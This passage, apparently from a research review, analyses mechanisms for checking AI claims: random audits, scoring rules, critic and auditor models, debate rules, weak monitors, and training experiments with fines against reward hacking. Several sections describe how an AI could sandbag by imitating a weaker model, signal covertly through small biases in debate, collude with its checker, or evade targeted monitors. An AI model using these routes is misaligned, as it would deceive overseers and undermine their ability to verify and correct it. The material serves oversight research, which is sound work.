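|---|---|---|
| 100% (no verification) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 37% | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 0% (perfect verification) | 0 | 0.50 |

With no verification, the seller charges everyone 0.5. As tests improve, it serves more buyers and charges more to those with higher values, until it can charge every buyer their full value. Even a very weak test is useful, because it can support a small difference in price. The same is true for an overseer that can adjust the reward for a claim. The sharp cutoff in the deterrence condition appears only when the reward and the penalty are fixed.

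Ball and Kattwinkel point out that if the seller could punish a failed test as severely as it liked, an imperfect test would work almost as well as a perfect one. This depends on honest buyers always passing their own test, since any who failed would bear the severe penalties too.

### Asking for a forecast

An overseer can avoid treating every failed check as a lie by asking the AI how likely its work is to hold up. Meir and colleagues develop this idea for students who report their own grades. They prove that when a supervised exam reveals a student's ability exactly, the best schemes are the cutoff rules described earlier, which give everyone a minimum grade and check higher reports more often. That is, for any scheme in which honesty is always best and honest students never lose, there is a cutoff rule that checks no more students and overstates grades by no more.

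In practice, a good student sometimes scores lower than usual. A cutoff rule would treat that as proof of cheating, so Meir and colleagues replace it with a scoring rule. We can adapt their simplest version to the literature searches. The AI reports x, the share of its searches that it expects to pass a check. With probability x, the expert repeats one of the searches, chosen at random.

- If there is no check, the AI earns x + 1/4.
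- If the search survives the check, the AI earns 1.25.
- If it does not, the AI earns −0.75.

If the true share is t, the AI's average reward works out as

t² + 1/4 − (x − t)².

The AI's expected score is highest when x, the share of its searches it reports as sound, equals t, the true share, so honest reporting is its best choice. If 75% of its searches are sound, it scores about 0.81 on average by saying so and 0.75 by claiming that all of them are. An AI that honestly reports a 2% error rate will still occasionally score −0.75, but it has no reason to change its report.

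The scheme does this by checking often and overpaying. An honest AI earns t plus an overpayment of (t − 1/2)², which reaches 0.25 when t is 0 or 1. If t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the overseer checks half the time and overpays by 1/12 on average. If one check revealed t exactly, a cutoff rule with the same maximum penalty could achieve the same average overpayment with checks only about 11% of the time.

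Larger penalties allow more accurate grades. But if grades cannot go below zero, Meir and colleagues suspect that an overseer can do no better than to choose at random between checking everyone and giving everyone full marks. They also show that if the overseer applies the scoring rule only to agents it checks and gives everyone else what they claim, with or without a fixed bonus, it would have to check everyone to get honest reports.

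A scoring rule also cannot correct a biased check. If the expert fails to notice 30% of unsound searches, an AI whose searches are 75% sound should expect 82.5% of them to pass, and it will report that figure. An overseer that knows the 30% miss rate can calculate the true 75% from the report. Otherwise, it gets an honest forecast of the expert's verdict.

### An imitation that no test exposes

For some false claims, d is zero, such as an AI's claim that it lacks an ability when it imitates a weaker AI well enough. The section on provable claims treated this as a lack of evidence, since an AI can prove that it has an ability but not that it lacks one. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) asks whether better questions or a better judge could expose the imitation.

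In one example, a judge shows an AI a worked solution to a problem and asks for an equivalent one. The solution's reasoning may be valid or flawed, and its final answer is a digit from 0 to 9. The judge looks only at the digit. One AI can tell valid reasoning from flawed but hides this by always returning a valid solution with the right digit. A second AI, which cannot tell the difference, does the same, so the judge sees identical replies from both.

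If the judge also learns to assess the reasoning, both AIs fail in exactly the same way whenever the original solution was flawed. The judge then knows that neither AI has shown the ability, but still can't tell which one has it.

If a strong AI can make every distinction that a weaker one makes, it has all the information that determines the weaker AI's reply to any input, so it can always give that same reply. If it does, a judge can't tell the two apart by asking questions, even by choosing each question after seeing the previous answer. An AI that claims an ability it lacks can be caught, because it must eventually give the same reply to two inputs that need different ones.

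A third AI in the example is honest but misreads 8 as 3. If the overseer treated failures on the original test as a sign of concealment, it would accuse this AI and clear the one that was hiding something. In the terms above, w would be larger than d, and the overseer would penalize only honest AIs.

Mahran's result shows that a strong AI can imitate a weaker one perfectly, but not that doing so is easy. The strong AI must be able to predict and reproduce the weaker one's behaviour, including its mistakes. The proof also assumes that an AI carries no memory from one question to the next. A judge can detect an imperfect imitation only on a question where it can perceive a difference between the two AIs' behaviour. It would then know that the AI is not the weaker model, but to conclude that the AI was hiding something, it would also need to know how honest weak models behave.

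The result does not cover evidence from outside the AI's behaviour, such as a log it cannot edit or a reading of its internal activity, or changes to the AI itself. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and colleagues told models to underperform and then added random noise to their weights. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The noise may have disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the ability, and the altered model is no longer the one that was imitating.

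### Work that nobody measures

An AI can also do poor work without making any false claim. It might run every search it reports but read the results carelessly. If the expert checks only whether the searches took place, the AI will pass.

Wang and Huang (2026) prove in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that we should expect this kind of neglect whenever an evaluation leaves out something the overseer values. They build on a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that people with several tasks shift their effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure.

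In their model, an AI divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work. Its choices depend partly on the evaluation and partly on the overseer's real aims, to the extent that training has instilled them. If the evaluation leaves out a quality, only those instilled aims lead the AI to work on it, so it gets less effort than the overseer would want.

For example, suppose a search has two equally important qualities, coverage and care, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. The overseer wants an even split. If the evaluation measures only coverage and has half the influence on the AI's choices, the AI puts 80% of its effort into coverage, and the work loses about 5% of its value. If the evaluation has 90% of the influence, the AI puts 99% of its effort into coverage, and the loss is about 23%.

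This kind of neglect can occur without the AI intending any harm, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends keeping it separate from cases where a model exploits or tampers with a test. A penalty for lying has no effect on this neglect because it involves no lie.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AIs get more tools, because an overseer cares about how tools work together as well as how each one works alone. If every pair matters, an overseer has 55 tools and pairs to evaluate when there are ten tools, and 5,050 when there are 100. If it could evaluate five of these per tool, it would cover 91% of them with ten tools but only 10% with 100.

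One objection is that the overseer could judge the finished work as a whole, but it cannot give weight to qualities it cannot see. Wang and Huang reply differently, arguing that a single score carries too little information to control so many qualities. This seems too strong, since even in their own model, a single score that weighted each quality properly would cause no distortion.

Their result does not apply if the evaluation covers everything the overseer values. They suggest that formal verification might achieve this, but the formal statement may still differ from what the overseer meant. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, including formal statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

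### Narrower claims and unpaid claims

An overseer can ask the AI to replace a claim that is hard to check with one that is easier to check. For example, the AI could report that it ran 12 specific queries in three databases and read the 30 most relevant abstracts, instead of reporting that no earlier work exists. The databases' records could confirm the queries, and a few questions about the abstracts would test whether the AI had read them. Replacing the claim raises d, so a smaller penalty will deter a false report.

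The overseer must then decide itself whether 12 queries were enough. Wang and Huang's argument also implies that an AI rewarded for running queries will put too little effort into choosing them. Narrower claims are therefore most useful when the overseer can judge from the details whether the work was adequate.

The overseer can also offer no reward for claims that no check can settle. The gain g from lying about them is then zero, so the AI has no reason to lie. But it also has no reason to do the work, apart from any concern for the overseer's aims that it got from training. If the overseer needs the searches, it may do better to offer a small reward for each one, no larger than the amount at which its weak checks still deter lying.

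Removing the unverifiable parts of a reward does not make the rest safe either. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that a simplified reward can usually still lead an AI to do worse by the overseer's real standard. If the AI can choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, only a simplified reward that is the same whatever the AI does rules this out. Other safe simplified rewards exist if the AI can choose only from a limited set of behaviours, so restricting what an AI can do may also make the overseer's rewards more reliable.

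Neither option helps with an AI that hides an ability, because the overseer may need to know about the ability whether or not it pays for the answer. Mahran concludes that a safety argument based only on behaviour has to assume the AI is cooperating. An overseer that doesn't want to assume this can stop relying on the AI's claim and give every AI only the permissions it would give a strong one, but this restricts weak AIs unnecessarily.

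## What does a second AI add, and who checks the checker?

Suppose the AI made up one of its 40 literature searches. If an expert checks eight at random, there is a 20% chance of including the false one. If a second AI, acting as a critic, knows which search is false and names it, the expert can confirm that with one check.

A less reliable critic is still useful. If it flags 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones, and one of the 40 claims is false, it raises 4.6 alarms on average, which an expert can usually check within the eight hours available. The chance of exposing the lie is then about 0.7, so the penalty needed to deter a lie worth 1 falls from 4 to about 0.43. The critic may have to repeat the searches, but that uses computing time rather than expert time.

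However, the critic's alarms are also claims, and the overseer can't check all of its silences.

### When a critic raises an alarm

Suppose the critic earns R if the expert confirms its alarm, pays a fine F if the claim turns out to be true, and gets nothing for staying silent. If it believes that a claim is false with probability b, an alarm earns it bR − (1 − b)F on average. It therefore raises the alarm when

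b ≥ F/(R + F).

The overseer can set this threshold by choosing R and F. In the inspection game, the overseer lost 1 for each check and 10 for each false claim it accepted, so a check was worthwhile if the claim had at least a 10% chance of being false. With a reward of 9 and a fine of 1, the critic speaks up at the same 10% threshold. If the reward and the fine were equal, it would keep quiet about a claim with a 30% chance of being false, even though checking it would save the overseer 2 on average.

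The critic's reward depends on the expert's verdict, so the critic has to predict the verdict as well as the truth. If the expert recognises only 70% of false claims, the threshold rises from 10% to about 14%. The critic has no reason to report a kind of lie that the expert never recognises.

### Rivals who can prove things

Economists have studied how much an overseer can learn from several informed agents when some of them have evidence. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, assume all the agents know the truth and the overseer does not. They look for rules under which every equilibrium leads to the decision the overseer wants, which is stricter than requiring that at least one does.

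The main example applies to an AI that would rather look weak. Suppose AI A may or may not be able to break into computer systems. As before, A can prove that it has this ability but can't prove that it doesn't. The overseer wants to restrict A's access only if A has the ability, and unrestricted access is worth at most 5 to A. AI B knows whether A has the ability but can't prove anything.

A first states whether it has the ability, and the overseer sets A's access according to that statement, whatever happens next. B can then accept the statement or challenge it. After a challenge, A can demonstrate the ability, and both AIs receive the following rewards.

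| A's statement | A's response to a challenge | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can" | Demonstrates the ability | −6 | −6 |
| "I can" | No demonstration | −6.1 | 6 |
| "I cannot" | Demonstrates the ability | −6 | 6 |
| "I cannot" | No demonstration | −6.1 | −6 |

Once B has challenged A, nothing A does can change its access, so A demonstrates the ability if it has it, because doing so saves 0.1. B can predict this, so it challenges false statements and accepts true ones. A would therefore lose at least 6 by making a false statement, which is more than the access is worth. In equilibrium, A tells the truth, B accepts it, and nobody pays a fine or demonstrates anything.

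Without B, the overseer could not get A to reveal an ability that A wanted to hide. Adding B makes this possible, even though B has no evidence of its own. The overseer also needs to know very little about what the AIs want, as long as the fines exceed anything they could gain from the decision. The rules still work if A can forge a demonstration, provided that forgery costs more than the 0.1 it would save.

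In practice, the 0.1 might not be enough. An AI that expects to meet the same overseer again could give up that amount to keep the ability secret. The overseer also has to promise to leave A's access unrestricted after watching A break into a system, and that promise is hard to believe. And if B challenges an honest A by mistake, A loses 6.

Ben-Porath and Lipman show that when the agents' preferences don't depend on the truth, such rules can produce different decisions in two situations if and only if at least one agent has different evidence in them. In the literature searches, a critic that finds an earlier paper can prove that a claim of "no earlier work" is false. But if no earlier paper exists, a careful search and an invented one may leave everyone with the same evidence, and then no set of rules can separate them.

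With three or more agents who can present all their evidence, the overseer can make the fines as small as it likes. But the rules are less natural because they use an integer game, in which agents who disagree compete to name the highest number, so disagreement is never an equilibrium.

Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Implementation with Evidence*, study a similar problem but let evidence be harder or more unpleasant to produce depending on what is true. A statement that is slightly unpleasant to make when false then counts as weak evidence. They find that an overseer with three or more agents can implement any decision rule if at least one agent has even a tiny preference for honesty and, whatever the outcome, at least two agents would prefer a different one.

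A tiny preference for the truth is enough because it breaks ties. Suppose all the agents agree on a false story. An agent that can switch to the truth without changing the outcome prefers to do so, and the rules can be written so that this switch breaks up the agreement. Where agents have only hard evidence and their preferences never vary, Kartik and Tercieux find that the overseer also needs some ability to reward them for providing it.

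### Choosing the winner of a debate

In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and the overseer picks a winner. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies how to pick the winner when the truth limits which arguments each side can make. Each debater wants only to win. The overseer first announces a rule that gives each side's chance of winning for every possible pair of arguments, and the debaters then choose their arguments.

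In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in minimum wages usually went with higher or lower productivity. Of the 40 relevant increases, 32 support one side and eight support the other. Two economists know all 40, but each has a fixed position to defend. The politician has time to verify only four examples from each economist. Both can find four, so asking them for examples would not show which side has more support.

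The politician can instead publish a random ranking of all possible sets of four examples and declare that the higher-ranked set wins. The ranking has nothing to do with wages. But an economist with 32 examples can choose from 35,960 sets of four, and one with eight examples can choose from only 70. The economist with eight therefore has a 70/36,030 chance, or about 0.2%, of having the highest-ranked set.

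If each economist also knows which examples the other has, a more elaborate rule reduces the error to less than 0.004%. The rule first makes a small random selection of sets, each of which beats every unselected set. The weaker side usually has none of the selected sets, while the stronger side has about 160. The rule then picks a winner at random for each pair of selected sets. The stronger side can almost always find a set that beats everything its opponent could submit, but only if it knows which examples the opponent has.

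Without that knowledge, extra arguments can even make the overseer's decisions worse. Suppose three arguments beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. If the side that should lose has one argument and the side that should win has only the argument that beats it, the right side always wins. If the side that should win has all three arguments but can't see its opponent's argument, it doesn't know which to use. Heckett and Conitzer show that every possible decision rule then picks the wrong side at least a sixth of the time.

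They also show that finding a good rule can be very hard. Given a rule and a full list of possible situations, a computer can quickly work out how often the rule will be wrong. But deciding whether there is a rule that is always right is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The list may also be enormous. In the wage example, each side has about 65 million conceivable sets of four, and a complete rule needs an entry for every pair.

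These results suggest that debates can be accurate even if the overseer checks very little, but only when the correct side has many more arguments available. The literature searches often won't meet this condition, because a single earlier paper outweighs hundreds of queries that found nothing. The overseer also has to stick to its rule, even if it finds the losing side's four examples more convincing.

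Even a debate that reaches the right answer can influence the overseer in ways the overseer didn't ask for. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) imagine an AI that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. There is more than enough evidence to prove this, so the AI can choose evidence that also suggests somebody neglected the maintenance.

In one form of debate about a long computation, one AI estimates a probability at each step and a rival can challenge any estimate. Both work from random samples, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. This lets the first AI shift all its estimates slightly up or down to signal something unrelated to the question. A small enough shift hardly changes its chance of winning, but the information conveyed grows with the number of rounds.

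As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the rival challenge the average error over many recent rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average but a constant push remains, so averaging over 100 rounds can reveal a push about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. Judging these challenges takes more work, and the remedy doesn't stop an AI from conveying information in other ways.

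### Scoring AIs on each other's reports

An overseer with no evidence may still be able to compare what two AIs report. In an example adapted from Bergemann and colleagues, two AIs each review half of a program. The program is sound with probability 1/2. If it isn't, it has one fault, equally likely to be in either half, and the AI that reviews that half finds it. The overseer wants to release both halves if the program is sound and neither if it isn't, but each AI always prefers to release its own half.

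Each AI's findings affect what it expects the other to report. If it finds a fault, the other half must be clean. If it finds nothing, there is a two in three chance that the other AI found nothing either. The overseer can therefore score each AI on how well the beliefs implied by its report predict the other AI's report.

| Report | Score if the other reports no fault | Score if the other reports a fault |
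|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other AI is honest, an AI that found nothing scores 5/9 on average by saying so and 1/3 by inventing a fault, while an AI that found a fault scores 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. The overseer then adds a reward that cancels each AI's preference for release and an unlimited penalty for releasing a half against instructions.

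Bergemann and colleagues prove that an overseer can use this method to obtain any outcome the AIs can produce. Their proof builds on a result by the economists Crémer and McLean. The theorem assumes that AIs of different types, meaning those with different private information or aims, always have different beliefs about one another, and that the overseer knows exactly which beliefs go with which type. It also requires unlimited rewards, because when two types have nearly the same beliefs, their scores differ only slightly. The overseer then has to multiply that difference until it outweighs anything the AI could gain by lying. A training method that rescales rewards would undo that multiplication.

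Another of their schemes makes each AI's reward depend on what the other does. Suppose two AIs each carry out a repair, and the right size is the same for both. One AI prefers repairs 0.35 too large, and the other prefers repairs 0.35 too small. If the overseer deducts 4.5 times the square of the difference in size between the two repairs from each AI's reward, each repair ends up 0.035 away from the right size. Larger deductions bring the repairs closer to it.

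The overseer has to know how the two AIs' biases are related, but not which AI has which bias. If both AIs preferred repairs that were 0.35 too large, they would agree, the deduction would be zero, and both repairs would be wrong. Two copies of the same model are likely to have the same bias, so this scheme would be of little use with them.

### A weak monitor for a stronger AI

The second AI may be much less capable than the first. In Bergemann and colleagues' last example, a strong AI carries out repairs, and only it can see how large they should be. A weak monitor can't do the repairs, but it can tell how biased the strong AI is, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor may also be biased toward repairs of a certain size.

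The overseer can give the monitor one of three powers. The monitor may only approve or reject the use of the strong AI, with a fixed repair of 0.5 after a rejection. It may limit the size of repairs. Or it may set the strong AI's rewards, for example by reducing them for every increase in repair size. The table gives the overseer's average loss, calculated from their formulas, when the monitor prefers repairs that are 0.1 too large.

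| Monitor's power | Strong AI has no bias | Strong AI has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Limit the size | 0.0027 | 0.0633 |
| Set rewards | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

A monitor that sets rewards can cancel the strong AI's bias completely, but it replaces that bias with its own. A monitor that can only approve or reject does no harm when the strong AI is unbiased. But because the monitor is also biased toward large repairs, it approves the strong AI with a bias of 0.3, even though the fixed repair would give the overseer a slightly smaller loss of 0.0833. In this example, the overseer should let the monitor only approve or reject if the chance that the strong AI is biased is below about 9%. It should let the monitor set limits if the chance is between 9% and 12%, and set rewards if the chance is above 12%.

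The overseer can do better still by restricting which rewards the monitor may choose. The monitor reports the strong AI's bias, and a formula turns the report into a charge that cancels exactly that much bias. The formula also allows two extreme repairs, one far too large and one far too small, with rewards set so that the strong AI would choose them only if the report was wrong. A monitor that wanted slightly larger repairs could understate the bias, but the strong AI would then sometimes carry out the far-too-large repair, a much worse outcome for the monitor. The monitor therefore reports the truth, and every repair is the right size. The overseer needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's own bias.

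This makes the monitor's honest mistakes damaging. If the absurd repairs have sizes of 1.6 and −0.6 and the monitor misjudges the strong AI's bias by 0.05, the strong AI will carry out one of them 5% of the time, and the overseer's average loss will be about 0.022. If the monitor instead set rewards freely and was equally likely to be 0.05 too high or too low, the average loss would be 0.0125. The proof assumes that the monitor reads the strong AI's bias perfectly, which is a demanding assumption for a weak system. The scheme also forbids every repair size that isn't on its list, which requires another unlimited penalty in the model.

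### When the auditor stops looking

In the examples so far, the second AI already knows what it needs to know. Agarwal and colleagues consider an auditor that has to decide whether looking is worthwhile. Their solver answers questions, and it gets an extra benefit Ω from every bad answer, such as a plausible guess where it should have admitted that it didn't know. It also receives r_A for an answer that passes an audit or that nobody audits, and r_M for a bad answer that the auditor catches. If the auditor checks a share p of answers, the solver prefers good answers when

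p(r_A − r_M) > Ω.

This is the deterrence condition again, with Ω as the gain g and r_A − r_M as g + L.

Each audit costs the auditor r_audit. It earns r_catch if the answer was bad and pays a further r_fp if the answer was good. If a share s of the answers is good, an audit earns it

r_catch − r_audit − s(r_catch + r_fp)

on average. This falls as s rises, so a better solver gives the auditor less reason to look. The result is another inspection game. In its only equilibrium, the auditor checks a share Ω/(r_A − r_M) of the answers, and the share of good answers is (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp).

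The next table shows what this implies when a bad answer gains the solver 1 and an audit costs the auditor 1.

| Solver's penalty L | Reward for a catch | Fine for a false alarm | Answers audited | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 25% |

A higher penalty for the solver again reduces checks but not bad answers. To get fewer bad answers, the overseer can reward the auditor more for catching them. Penalizing the auditor for false alarms leads to more bad answers.

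The solver and auditor may never reach this equilibrium in training, because each keeps adjusting to the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards during training. Because models learn gradually, an overseer might be able to keep the solver honest while the auditor checks little, which would not last under fixed rewards.

### The coding experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model. One copy, the solver, wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, then either wrote one test it expected the program to fail or raised no objection. A separate set of tests showed whether the program was correct.

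Training ran for 80 rounds. At the start of each round, a controller picked one of eight sets of rewards for the two models, favouring those that had recently scored well. The score was 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a bad program that it caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bad program that got through.

| Training method | Share of all samples that were wrong answers |
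|---|---|
| Before training | 0.619 |
| Adaptive rewards | 0.286 |
| Fixed rewards for correctness | 0.608 |
| Fixed default rewards | 0.598 |
| Solver trained alone | 0.622 |

The run with the default rewards failed as the theory predicts. As the solver improved, the auditor had less to gain from checking. By round 46 the auditor raised no objection to 99.7% of programs, and almost every bad program got through.

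Much of the improvement under adaptive rewards came from the solver declining more often, and it seems to have declined the tasks it was more likely to fail. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer, it failed on 86% of the tasks it would have declined, compared with 58% of all tasks. The overseer of the literature searches wants something close to this, an AI that admits when it hasn't done the work.

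On 400 new tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, wrong answers made up 57% of samples with adaptive rewards and 84% with fixed rewards for correctness. But the adaptive solver solved fewer tasks overall and scored lower than the untrained model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the low score to how often it declined. The scoring rule may also contribute, because a bad program that the auditor catches earns five times as much as declining.

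The auditor contributed less than the solver. On the original tasks, the pair scored −0.05 before training. A fully trained solver with an untrained auditor scored 0.18, and an untrained solver with a fully trained auditor scored 0.09. A version with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter auditor scored 0.17, which is some evidence that a weaker model can serve as the auditor.

Each method had only one training run, so chance may account for some of the differences. The comparison also covers just two sets of fixed rewards, and a better fixed set might have done as well as the adaptive ones. The controller also had test results showing whether each program was correct, whereas an overseer of literature searches would have to pay an expert for comparable information.

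### Reviewing the auditor's silences

For work without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose a procedure that they did not use in their experiment. The auditor flags the answers it thinks are wrong, and a judge, such as a human expert, examines every flagged answer. The judge also examines each unflagged answer with a small probability ρ. The overseer secretly draws this sample after both AIs have finished. If the judge finds a bad answer that the auditor did not flag, both AIs lose reward.

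If the overseer reviews a fraction ρ of the answers the auditor didn't flag, an auditor that never flags anything can no longer hide every error. But the overseer must not record an answer as correct when nobody has judged it. When it estimates how many answers are bad, it should give each reviewed answer that the auditor didn't flag a weight of 1/ρ, so if it reviews a tenth of them, each one counts as ten.

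The overseer's reviews also give the critic a reason to look, but a weak one if false claims are rare. Suppose 2% of claims are false, and a careful look costs the critic 0.5 per claim. With a reward of 9 for a correct alarm, looking earns the critic only 0.18 per claim on average. If the overseer reviews a tenth of the unflagged claims, the penalty for an exposed miss has to be 160 for looking to break even. This penalty has to grow as false claims become rarer. The overseer could instead plant some false claims of its own. If these made up 5% of what the critic saw, looking would earn about 0.62 per claim, which is more than it costs, but only if the critic couldn't tell the planted claims from real ones.

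### When solver and auditor act together

All of these schemes can fail if the two AIs cooperate against the overseer. In Ben-Porath and Lipman's example, a challenge to a false statement takes 6 from A and gives 6 to B, so the pair gains nothing overall. If B stays silent, A keeps access worth up to 5.

The scores for the two AIs that review a program have the same weakness. If both always report no fault, each scores 7/9, more than the 2/3 they average by being honest, and the overseer releases every faulty program. Either AI could do better by breaking the agreement and reporting a fault, which would score 1, so two selfish AIs shouldn't be able to keep it. Two copies of one model might, because each can expect the other to reason as it does.

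Debate is safer in one way, because one side's win is the other's loss, so the debaters cannot increase their combined reward by colluding. But they may still have a reason to collude if they care about the decision itself. If both want the overseer to trust a certain system, the one arguing against it could lose on purpose.

Agarwal and colleagues recall Becker and Stigler's proposal to pay law enforcers enough to make collusion unattractive. This is harder when the overseer rewards the critic for each lie it exposes. Suppose the solver gains 1 from an undetected lie and loses 4 from a caught one. If the critic's reward is more than 4, the pair can gain by having the solver lie on purpose so that the critic can expose it. With the earlier reward of 9 and fine of 1, they would gain 5 each time. Reducing these to 3.6 and 0.4 removes the gain and keeps the critic's threshold at 10%.

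The pair can also profit from a lie that the critic ignores, and only the random reviews can deter that. If M is the critic's penalty for an exposed miss, a review costs the pair L + M. Such lies therefore don't pay as long as

ρ ≥ g/(g + L + M).

If M is 5, ρ has to be at least 0.1, which means four reviews for 40 claims. An overseer with no critic needs eight. So even a critic that always colludes can halve the number of reviews, because the overseer can punish two AIs for the same lie. If the overseer can't penalise the critic for staying silent, it still needs eight.

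This calculation assumes that the two AIs act to raise their combined reward. They could do this without any secret agreement. If a developer uses one model in both roles and trains it on both sets of rewards, training will favour whatever raises the total. Using separately trained models removes this pressure, though they may still have learned similar habits from similar data.

Adding critics makes it harder for all of them to stay silent, since any one of them can earn the reward by raising an alarm. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that each critic may leave the work to the others, or raise an alarm only because another one did. They suggest rewarding a critic only when its alarm helps reach a correct verdict, but acknowledge that it may be hard to tell which alarms did.

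## Do language models respond to checks as the theory predicts?

Checks can change a language model's behaviour through penalties during training, whether or not the model knows the rule, or through a prompt that describes the rule to a trained model. A developer can use both methods, but a company that rents a trained model can usually use only the prompt.

### Fines in training

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. The first model can learn to raise its score without writing better answers, for instance by adding bullet points or inventing confident details. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) call the unearned part of the score "rent", the economists' word for income that reflects no useful contribution. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, they test whether random checks reduce this rent.

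The proxy reward in the experiment is the score from a small reward model. The gold reward is the average score from two larger reward models, which stands for an answer's true quality. Both rewards use the same scale, and an answer's rent is its proxy reward minus its gold reward.

The overseer checks each answer with probability q. An unchecked answer earns its proxy reward, and a checked answer earns

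gold reward − F × (rent above a tolerance),

where F sets the size of the fine. About 10% of the model's answers exceeded the tolerance before this training began.

In the main test, the expected fine, q × F, is always 1, but the fine is either rare and large or frequent and small. Becker's theory implies that this difference shouldn't matter. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with about 1.7 billion parameters, for 600 steps under each rule. For 300 prompts, two judge models then compared its answers with those it gave before this training. The win rate in the table is how often the judges preferred the newer answer. The unearned share is the part of the rise in proxy reward that wasn't matched by a rise in gold reward.

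| Rule | Answers checked | Fine F | Win rate | Unearned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | none | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| Random checks | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| Random checks | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| Random checks | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| Random checks, no fine | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| Targeted checks | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 | 0.05 |
| Every answer checked, no fine | 100% | 0 | 0.757 | −0.26 |

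Across the three rules with the same expected fine, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the checking probability (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). Rare checks with large fines were barely better than no checks.

The fine seems to matter more than the extra information that checks add to training. At a checking rate of 5%, replacing the proxy reward with the gold reward raised the win rate by 0.014, and adding the fine brought the total increase to 0.043. There was no run without fines at a checking rate of 20%, where the gold reward enters training four times as often.

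### Why a rare fine of 50 did so little

The deterrence condition explains some of the difference. For one extra unit of rent above the tolerance, g is 1 and L is F, so the model gains (1 − q) − qF on average. When qF is 1, this equals −q, so all three rules make extra rent unprofitable. However, the model loses an average of 0.2 per extra unit when the overseer checks 20% of answers, but only 0.02 when it checks 2%.

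Trial runs of 150 steps fit the same condition. At checking rates like these, extra rent is still profitable when the expected fine is 0.1 or 0.3, and those fines closed only 17% and 20%, respectively, of the gap in rent between no checks and checking everything. An expected fine of 1 closed 44%.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to noise. Their training method scales each update by the difference between an answer's reward and the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. The most negative difference was −1.3 without checks, −7.5 with checks on 20% of answers, and −28.7 with checks on 2%, so a few fined answers dominated the updates.

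Each training step used 512 answers, so a 2% check rate means about ten checks. If a tenth of the answers exceed the tolerance, only about one check leads to a fine. The update then pushes the model hard away from everything in that answer, including whatever was good about it. At a 20% check rate, the fines are spread across about ten answers, so the effects of their accidental features partly cancel out.

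Becker's offender knows the odds and can weigh an average punishment, whereas a model in training learns only from the fines in its batches. Many small updates would in principle average out the noise, but 600 steps may be too few. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows a similar growth in noise under a payment scheme that divides each checked result by the probability of checking it. It held the agents' reports fixed, so it did not test how the agents would react.

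The evidence against Becker's prediction is weaker than the headline slope suggests. Most of the rise in win rate came between check rates of 2% and 5%, where the unearned share hardly changed. A fine of 50 at the 2% rate thus limited the unearned share about as well as a fine of 20 at the 5% rate, and the two rules differed only in the quality that judges saw. Each rule had three runs, and results varied most at 5%. An overseer should probably still prefer frequent checks with small fines in training, since they did at least as well on both measures, although this approach requires more checks.

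Checks fail more clearly when penalties are both light and rare. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) measures the ratio of the average monitor penalty to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps of training. A higher ratio correlated with less reward hacking, with a correlation of −0.65. When the penalty was small and the monitor caught few hacks, the model learned to hack without first learning to evade the monitor. The paper also warns that if the penalty becomes the largest part of the reward, the model may mainly learn to evade the monitor.

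### Random and targeted checks

Wang and colleagues also tried a rule that picks suspicious answers to check. It uses a second small reward model, built on a model from a different family, and checks an answer whenever the first reward model scores it higher than the second by more than a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that the rule would check 5% of the model's original answers. As training changed the model, the gap between the two scores grew, and the rule ended up checking 8.2% of answers.

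Targeted checks gave the highest win rate of any rule that left some answers unchecked, but they raised it by less per thousand checks (0.0026) than random checks at a 5% rate (0.0028). Random checks also stayed within budget. At a 20% rate, however, they raised the win rate by only about 0.0008 per thousand checks.

Under a targeted rule, a model can influence which of its answers are checked, much as an AI could mislabel a literature search as background to avoid a check. Wang and colleagues looked for such avoidance with a method from tax research called bunching, which tests whether unusually many taxpayers report incomes just below a threshold. Under targeted checks, 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the checking threshold. Under random checks, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The interval for the 3.6-point difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6, so the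 difference could be due to chance. Any avoidance was also too small to reduce the number of checks, which rose during training.

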